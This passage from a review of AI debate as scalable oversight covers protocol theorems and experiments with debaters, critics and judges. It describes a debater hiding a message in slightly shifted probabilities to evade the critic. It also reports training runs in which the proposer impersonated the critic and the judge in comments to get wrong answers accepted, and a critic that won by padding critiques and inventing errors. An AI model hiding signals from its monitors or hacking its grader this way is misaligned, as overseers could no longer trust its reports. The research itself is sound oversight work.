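Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob uses the same strategy against every opponent, and the guarantee applies to each question separately. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a single answer the judge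 can check. Alice wins if that answer is right.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the theory of computation. A block is a set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Each block has a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any given subclaim must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this rule.

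For example, three witnesses all say that a traffic light was red, and the judge goes by the majority. Any two of them would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong, so each of the three pairs is a block. Each witness belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If the light wasn't red, at least two witnesses are wrong, so if Bob questions one at random, he has at least a 2/3 chance of choosing a wrong one. This minimum is 1 divided by the total weight, and the same relation holds for any way of combining subclaims.

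| How the subclaims support the claim | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must be true | 1 of 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Majority of 3 witnesses, all agree | 2 of 3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 support it | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 support it | 1 of 50 | 50 | 2% |

This measure equals the smallest ρ for which an argument is stable, so both protocols can handle the same arguments.

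An honest Alice always wins if she has an argument within the limit and can answer all its subclaims. A false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρᵈ over d levels, whatever strategy Alice uses. Suppose an argument has five levels and every claim rests on 99 papers, 66 of which Alice says support it. The full tree has about 9.5 billion final claims. A single debate has at least about a 1 in 880 chance of catching a false answer, so roughly 2,000 debates would catch it 90% of the time.

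The saving is this large only because the argument can still hold when some of its parts are wrong. If every claim needs all four of its parts to be true, Bob has a one-in-1,024 chance over five levels, no better than the random critic in the earlier example.

Bob only has to understand how the parts support the whole and then choose at random, without judging whether any of Alice's answers is true. For arguments that fit the limit, he can be much weaker than the opponent that the original proposal required. The protocol relies on robust arguments and many repetitions instead of his skill at finding flaws. A Bob who knew where the lie was could win in a single debate. When Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy, they mean that a Bob who follows the rules is almost certain to win after enough repetitions, whatever Alice does.

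They expect this to make training more stable than a game in which Bob has to keep adapting, though they report no training experiments.

They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If sensitivity is 4 at each of five levels and the final questions are all different, being right 90% of the time takes at least 819 human judgments. This number includes the judgments Bob predicts for himself and those the judge makes, and the bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to one question, but only because the debaters go through the full argument.

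Random challenges can do far better on computations that Alice can express as polynomials. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could extend this to human judgment, since it would require something like reading the code behind a person's verdict. They suggest looking for other ways past the limit, perhaps by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### A correct verdict with a hidden message

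A debater can answer the question truthfully and still influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using the version of doubly-efficient debate where raters may disagree. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice correctly says it is. She also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question, so she favours evidence that hints at it.

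In the mathematical model, Alice's probabilities only have to be close to the true ones. She can raise them all slightly if some hidden fact is true and lower them slightly if it is false, keeping each one accurate enough that Bob has no grounds to object. With K = 1, she can shift every probability by up to 1/2,400, and her chance of winning changes by less than 1.4 percentage points. But the information carried by the shifts grows in proportion to the number of steps.

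At that size, the formula gives several million steps to send one yes-or-no fact, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Debates in ordinary language are much shorter, but they give Alice far more freedom to choose which true things to mention and in what order. The theorem doesn't measure how much she could convey that way.

Under the existing rules, Bob can challenge only one probability at a time, so making him more capable wouldn't solve the problem. Holland and colleagues propose letting him also challenge the average error over many recent steps. With a window of 10,000 steps, this would detect a consistent shift about 100 times smaller than a single-step check could. With this check, an Alice whose shift is large enough to detect wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right. Checking the whole window takes the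 judge more work, and the result covers only this way of sending a message.

### What the theorems leave to experiment

All these guarantees assume that the debaters learn the right strategies. Guan and Hou tested this assumption for prover-estimator debate, using language models with one to eight billion parameters to answer questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger models checked the final claims. Guan and Hou trained Bob directly on those verdicts, which are simpler feedback than the protocol's own scoring, and updated Bob five times as often as Alice.

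Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. In a sample debate, he gave probabilities close to 50% even though he could see the passage. Alice barely changed during training, and her subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the equilibrium the theory describes, and say that model size doesn't fully explain the failure. Their evidence for this is weak because they used shallow debates, tried no models above eight billion parameters and built no test for obfuscation.

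The theorems also assume that the judge's answers are true. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could steer every debate towards that bias. Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. He was particularly concerned about using such methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

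A third assumption is that true answers usually have stable arguments. As stated, the accuracy theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees that Alice is right at least 95% of the time, with five levels and ρ = 4, only if all but about two questions in a million have such an argument. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in that argument.

Barnes praised the technical work but said the protocol didn't solve her original examples, where the difficulty was letting honest but fragile arguments through. She would like a protocol that could recognise when the debaters can quickly tell which part of an argument would contain a flaw if there were one. Irving agreed with her assessment.

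Mathematical proofs are fragile arguments because one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work well if most important questions fell clearly into one of those two categories.

According to the 2025 post, an argument that rests on uncertain evidence can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports it, but someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that share one flawed dataset, for example, can all be wrong for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell if evidence is independent.

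Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case with Buhl, proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another specific theorem. They can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could describe a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's author would have chosen the actual proof. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that explanation would look like.

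## Whether more skilled debaters lead judges to better verdicts

It is hard to test whether training finds the strategies that the theorems describe. Researchers can much more easily have models or people debate in front of a judge, without further training, and count the correct verdicts. By comparing debaters of different ability, they can see whether greater skill helps the judge before anyone trains on the verdicts.

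Skill could push verdicts either way, because a better debater can make a stronger case for a false answer as well as for a true one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured these two abilities separately. They gave each model one Elo rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. When two copies of a model debate each other, the formula for the correct side's chance of winning is:

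1 / (1 + 10^((incorrect rating − correct rating)/400))

If the two debaters' ratings are equal, the judge is right half the time, however skilled the debaters are. A lead of 100 points for the correct side gives 64% accuracy, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. So more skill leads to better verdicts only if it helps the correct side more than the incorrect side.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

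Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues used it for one- and two-turn debates between people. According to Kenton and colleagues, these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with practised debaters and debates that lasted as long as the judge wanted. They recruited 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story that the judge did not read. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine, so a full round could reveal about 1.8% of the story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debates were only 68% as long.

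When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate improves with the debaters' skill while consultancy gets worse. The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which better debaters would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the wrong verdicts came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, and better consultants would hide more. The comparison between people and GPT-4 was not perfectly controlled, however, because the team added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project.

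Khan and colleagues varied skill more systematically. They made 20 debaters from four language models, partly by best-of-N sampling, in which a model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument and another model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. This process did not reward correct answers. The researchers rated the debaters in a tournament, then had two copies of each debate new questions. Higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the correct side's advantage grew with the rating.

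Here are the results for GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants that picked the best of 16 versions:

| What the judge had | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% |

More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, partly because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A consultant that always persuaded the judge would therefore leave the judge right exactly half the time. In a debate, only one side can win, so more persuasive debaters don't have to reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%.

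*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) raises a similar concern about persuasion without an opponent. True claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI than when it was a person. Among people who were initially unsure, AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. The paper suggests that the remaining advantage of true claims may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

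In the debates by Khan and colleagues, the truth may have had an advantage partly because the models were reluctant to lie. Debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. The researchers reduced this problem by rewriting the prompts and choosing more plausible wrong answers, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work as well with deceptive models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in 2024 that training models to win debates through self-play made judges more accurate.

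In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the debaters' instructions rather than their individual arguments. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, authority and emotional appeal. One was an instruction to use logical deduction, and another to invent data. Over 20 generations, copies of a Qwen 2.5 model debated QuALITY questions using the prompts. After each generation, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family, and a model wrote variations on the rest.

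In one run, the prompts' ratings correlated strongly with judge accuracy on new questions (r = 0.89), but there were only ten new questions. Also, one of the seven prompt families was a control group in which the researchers kept the worst prompts instead of the best. The contrast between these prompts and the others could account for much of the correlation.

Reedi and colleagues also evolved prompts for pairs of debaters who worked together to lead the judge to the right answer. These prompts often did better than prompts selected for persuasion on the questions used to select them, but their accuracy dropped by up to 14 percentage points more on new questions. The difference was clearest when there were few questions to select on. However, in a run with 100 questions, the deception family of prompts overtook the logic family in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues therefore advise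 against selecting for persuasion alone.

### Why a hidden text favours debate

In all these experiments except perhaps the earliest, the judge's main handicap was not having read the story. Debaters can fix that by quoting the decisive sentence, which a judge who reasons as well as they do can understand equally well. A system that is better than its judge at mathematics has a harder task, because the judge may see every line of a proof and still not know whether it is right.

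The judge can also trust the quotations because they are verified. Otherwise, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge couldn't tell. Khan and colleagues tested this by changing what the debaters could submit. Judges did worse with only arguments and much better with only quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest debater more opportunity to mislead. Much of the benefit of these debates therefore came from the debaters finding evidence.

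Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit remains when no text is hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, and the other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

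In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when an article was hidden from the judge, but judges who could read the article did better still. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies. Best-of-N sampling, which had helped a great deal in Khan and colleagues' study, had little effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is part of the problem, since developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge debates.

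In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues tested more than a dozen models as debaters and judges. More capable judges were more accurate, but more capable debaters made the judges neither better nor worse. The researchers had expected debater skill to make no difference, since both sides of a debate improve together. The pattern was similar for general-knowledge questions, logic puzzles and QuALITY, so a hidden text does not guarantee that debater skill will help. However, they used only 20 questions from each set, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

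The 51.7% success rate for debate across a 400-point gap should also be compared with a baseline of 50%, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. A random player in the other games almost never wins, so debate's lead at that gap comes mostly from its higher baseline. The estimate falls towards 50% as the gap grows.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

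In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal investigated when debate helps without hidden text. The judge saw a problem and a proposed solution and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every solution, so they knew which verdicts were right.

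The proposer argued for its own solution rather than an assigned one, and the critic could agree or disagree. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued for the same solution without a critic. This baseline is harder to beat than consultancy with assigned answers.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The first combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and the second does the same for rejected and incorrect solutions. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because the judge never rejects an incorrect solution.

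Debate helped three of the five pairs of models:

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
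| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without a critic. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the code problems, so the critic's benefit there was not due only to the extra computation it uses.

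Most of the improvement came from judges catching incorrect solutions. Their F1 score for incorrect solutions rose by 21 to 25 points, compared with 4 to 7 for correct ones. When only the proposer spoke, judges became more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. The critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail or a grid that broke the proposed rule. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It tended to reject correct solutions when it judged alone, so the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

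One difference in the pairs that benefited was that the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at this, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage alone was not enough for a pair to benefit.

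The judge also had to check what the critic said. The last column of the table comes from a review of the judges' reasoning. When a critic joined the discussion, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped working through the problem and summarised both sides' arguments, treating the critic's objection as evidence instead of checking it.

Three pairs met both conditions and two met neither, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, and two of those three were the only pairs to work on logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

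In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. A developer could have scored about as well by using the critic's opinion without a judge. A judge becomes necessary when the critic might lie, but here the critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not trained with rewards for misleading anyone. The results therefore show that a judge can use a good critic's knowledge, but provide less evidence about whether it can resist being misled.

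A stronger judge could make debate more useful, because it is more likely to test the critic's claims, or less useful, because it has less to learn from them. The judge's ability to solve problems alone did not predict which of the five pairs would benefit. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and gained almost nothing. But these judges worked on different tasks, and none of the pairs shared a debater. Khan and colleagues compared judges on the same transcripts of the hidden-story debates and found that stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill.

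Rebuttals did not improve judges' verdicts. Judges who read only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the full debate, and the two groups agreed on 94% to 99% of solutions. Khan and colleagues also found that their AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate as debates went on. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect.

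In a debate tree, each reply is supposed to bring the dispute closer to something the judge can check. These results seem to count against that idea, but none of the experiments enforced the rules that make a debate narrow. The debaters did not have to stake the outcome on one subclaim, and the judge ruled on the whole transcript. On a competition problem, a critic can often identify the decisive flaw in the first message, leaving nothing to uncover in later turns. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals might still be useful in training even if they don't change a verdict.

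### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the hidden-story experiments usually started with no idea which answer was right. Carro and colleagues studied judges who already had a belief that the debate might have to overturn. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept false claims about how the United States regulated them. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges began with the correct general belief about their topic.

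Debate helped the human judges, but they were still right only 57.6% of the time when choosing between two statements. Khan and colleagues reported 88%, even though their debaters were much less capable. The debaters here had no verified quotations to offer, so the judges had to weigh one confident account against another. The judges' confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

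When groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

GPT-5.2 was the only AI judge that improved significantly. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so it did no better than chance after reading a debate between much stronger models.

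To give the AI judges room to improve, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false general belief. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debates to 8.1% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly reflect how models follow instructions, because the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were good enough.

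Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. In three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, though the reversal was not statistically significant with three judges. In panels of identical models, agreement after a debate is therefore poor evidence that the debate led the judges to the right answer.

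Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds. They also suggest that the gap in ability between debater and judge can be too small or too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to the debaters to learn from them, and the smallest models may have been too weak to assess the arguments. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. The human judges also benefited from debate, even though they probably faced the widest gap.

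### Letting the two sides settle their disagreement

A weak judge might do better if it didn't have to choose between two skilled opponents. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models to work together. Each model states an answer and its reasons. They then look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. At each turn, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange and decides.

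Jiang and colleagues compared this with debates in which neither side could change its answer. They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which one model had initially been right and the other wrong. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
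| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always choosing the stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. With debate, the judges' average accuracy was no better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers, so on average the arguments did not help these judges pick the right one. The judges did better when they read two separate arguments with no replies.

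With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but with the two stronger groups of judges it was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues think that stronger judges can follow a complicated dispute and learn from it, while weak judges find it easier to check an agreed answer.

However, the weak judges showed little sign of checking the models' answers. When the two models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether they had agreed on the right answer, and they often hadn't. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer in 36% of its moves. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering more than 100 subjects, the judges who relied on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 40%. On average, disagreement resolution also did slightly worse than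 always taking the first answer of whichever model was stronger on these questions (last row of the table).

Disagreement resolution assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that debate is similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But debate is supposed to give one model a reason to expose the other. Disagreement resolution rewards both models for reaching the same goal, and a judge who accepts any agreement would also accept a shared lie. The method is a reasonable way to combine the knowledge of models that developers already trust, but using it instead of debate to supervise models that might deceive removes the opponent that the original debate proposal relied on.

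The debates in this comparison also differ somewhat from those Irving and colleagues described. They wanted evenly matched debaters, but here one model was right almost twice as often as the other. On about 35% of the questions, the weaker model had the correct answer and had to defend it against a stronger opponent.

### What explains the conflicting results

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. With an AI judge, the debates by Khan and colleagues scored 22 points higher than consultancy and 28 points higher than the judge alone, but 17 points lower than the same judge with access to the story. The debates by Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy by about 30 points over the judge alone, mainly because they narrowed a long list of options to two. Debate also compares more favorably with a consultant assigned an answer than with a proposer defending its own solution.

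The task matters because debaters can help only if they can point to something the judge can verify, such as a quotation from a story, an input that crashes a program or a grid that breaks a rule. A judge may be unable to verify an argument about graduate-level chemistry if it is a small model that cannot tell valid steps from invalid ones. This explains the large gains on hidden stories and some code and logic problems, and the chance-level results on expert questions. Hidden text is therefore only one case where debaters can offer verifiable evidence, and an easy one, because almost any judge can read a quotation.

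The judge has to know less than the debaters, but enough to check the evidence they cite. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judge models that already knew the answers had little to gain from debate. Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20B had more room to improve, but they followed the arguments poorly or didn't test them. Human judges did well when debaters quoted from a story and only moderately well when debaters made unsupported claims about technology, so even a good judge depends on the evidence debaters can provide.

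These differences also affect how much debater skill helps. Khan and colleagues and Reedi and colleagues found that skill helped, but both tested it on stories the judge could not see and defined it as the ability to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit across a wider range of tasks, and Engels and colleagues found none. If Elasky and colleagues are right, a more capable model is a more useful critic only when its lead over the judge in spotting errors grows, and its own errors may become harder to spot at the same time. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had already found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced answers that were harder to criticise.

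## Whether the opponent must be trained along with the proposer

In most of those experiments, the debaters had finished training before the debates began. A proposer that is still being trained can learn to exploit a fixed critic's blind spots. Training the critic as well could prevent this, but it takes more compute, makes training less stable and lets the critic learn tricks of its own. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether training the critic is necessary.

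### Training both players on mathematics

In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave competition-style mathematics problems to a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was grading a model that was better at the task.

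The researchers compared three sources of reward for the proposer, Alice:

| What decides Alice's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| The judge, after also reading a critique by Bob, who trains too | 4 | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers gives a rough ceiling, 4.67 percentage points above training without a critic. Debate was 2.11 points above training without a critic, so it closed 45% of the gap. That share is sensitive to small errors because the gap is small and the ceiling comes from one run. A ceiling one point higher would make the share 37%, and a ceiling one point lower would make it 57%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts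 at the same problem as independent.

They consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near the peak is safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

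The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose the judge accepts a correct and b incorrect answers, and rejects c correct and d incorrect ones. The coefficient is:

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the incorrect ones. The coefficient is 0.52. If Alice learns to sound more convincing, and the judge then accepts 68 correct and 27 incorrect answers, the coefficient falls to 0.15. Judge accuracy understates the damage, falling only from 80% to 71%. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

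In runs without the critic, Bob, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions included such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile that the boss adds to during the day, and Alice had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. She assumed that the ninth letter always arrived just before the afternoon's typing began, and answered 128 instead of 704. The real judge accepted her solution, which included remarks that "Bob" had found no flaws and that the "judge" could easily follow the logic.

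With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop this habit, though she still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### When did each player stop improving?

A steady win rate can't show whether training has finished, because two players who improve equally fast keep the same win rate against each other. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, 5% of the training run apart.

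Later versions of Alice won more often against the same Bob until training was about 40% complete, and later versions of Bob improved against the same Alice until about 25%. After that, neither player made consistent progress. There was no clear sign of cycling, in which each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one.

Most of Bob's measurable progress therefore came early. He may have had to keep learning in order to restrain Alice, or a Bob who stopped after the first quarter might have done as well. Matches between neighbouring versions can't answer this, because Alice might need much longer to find a way around a Bob who had stopped learning.

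### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. The coefficient fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and slowest when Alice could also reply to the critique. With the reply, Alice's accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the reply had given no advantage, so an extra turn seems to help mainly when the judge is weak.

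In another test, Alice was told to give a convincing wrong answer. At first she complied, sometimes mentioning the instruction in her solution. She then learned to ignore it during training, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic, but the judge was more robust in debate.

With the weaker judge, they also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Bob often succeeded by inventing errors, and training did not correct this. Alice still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in normal debates. This fits the earlier point that a proposer can learn from an unreliable judge as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues call the test mild because an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than a learned tendency.

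### Why Bob needed a word limit

Training both players did not work until the researchers restricted Bob. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report in their post on the experiment that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think Bob also benefits from moving second, because he can tailor his critique to her solution, while her solution has to withstand any critique he might choose.

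The main runs limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning had no limit. Results were similar at all three lengths, although at 150 words Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate.

A word limit also removes useful explanations. In one debate, Bob needed fewer than 100 words to point out that Alice's minimum value was impossible because the equation behind it didn't have the three positive solutions she needed. An error in a long proof might take several paragraphs to explain, and the same limit would stop Bob from explaining it. Kenton and colleagues believe that with current models, a critic will hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

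Bob's instructions mattered less than his reward. The default prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. A different prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against Alice led to the same behaviour.

Another experiment suggests that Bob knew more than he could convey to the judge. When Kenton and colleagues fixed Alice and rewarded Bob for classifying her answers correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the true verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give him clear feedback, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Training the critic further has limited value if the judge doesn't respond to better critiques.

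### The argument for a critic that learns

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model optimised strongly enough against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws. A judge paired with a fixed critic is harder to fool than a judge alone, but the pair is still a fixed source of reward, so the same concern applies.

Other ways of helping the judge without an opponent did not stop the hacking. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when it compared two solutions and picked the better one. When she had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

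Kenton and colleagues also tried fixed critics in preliminary runs and got results similar to or worse than training without a critic. They conclude that training Bob alongside Alice is essential.

### Building a small debate tree by sampling

Arcadia Alignment tested the same idea without training any model. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some runs, 20 rebuttals to each critique. These formed a finite debate tree. At the end of each branch, a weaker judge gave a probability that the solution was correct.

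The group then used best-of-N to imitate stronger players. In best-of-n, a player draws n options at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the best score. If the pool has N options and r is an option's rank, counting up from the worst, the chance of choosing that option is:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With two options and n = 2, the player chooses the better option 3/4 of the time and the worse one 1/4 of the time. With 50 options and n = 10, the player chooses one of the top ten about 89% of the time. The formula accounts for every possible draw, so the group could make either player stronger without generating anything new.

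The calculation starts with the critic, who prefers low scores. It gives each solution a value that takes the critic's choice into account, and the proposer then chooses between solutions using those values. Here is a tiny version with made-up scores:

| Program | Judge alone | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critique | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.675 |
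| Obvious bug | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Subtle bug | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Suppose the proposer's pool contains the correct program and the one with the obvious bug. Without selection, the proposer is right half the time. If it uses best-of-2 against the judge alone, it picks the buggy program whenever either sample is buggy, so its accuracy falls to 25%.

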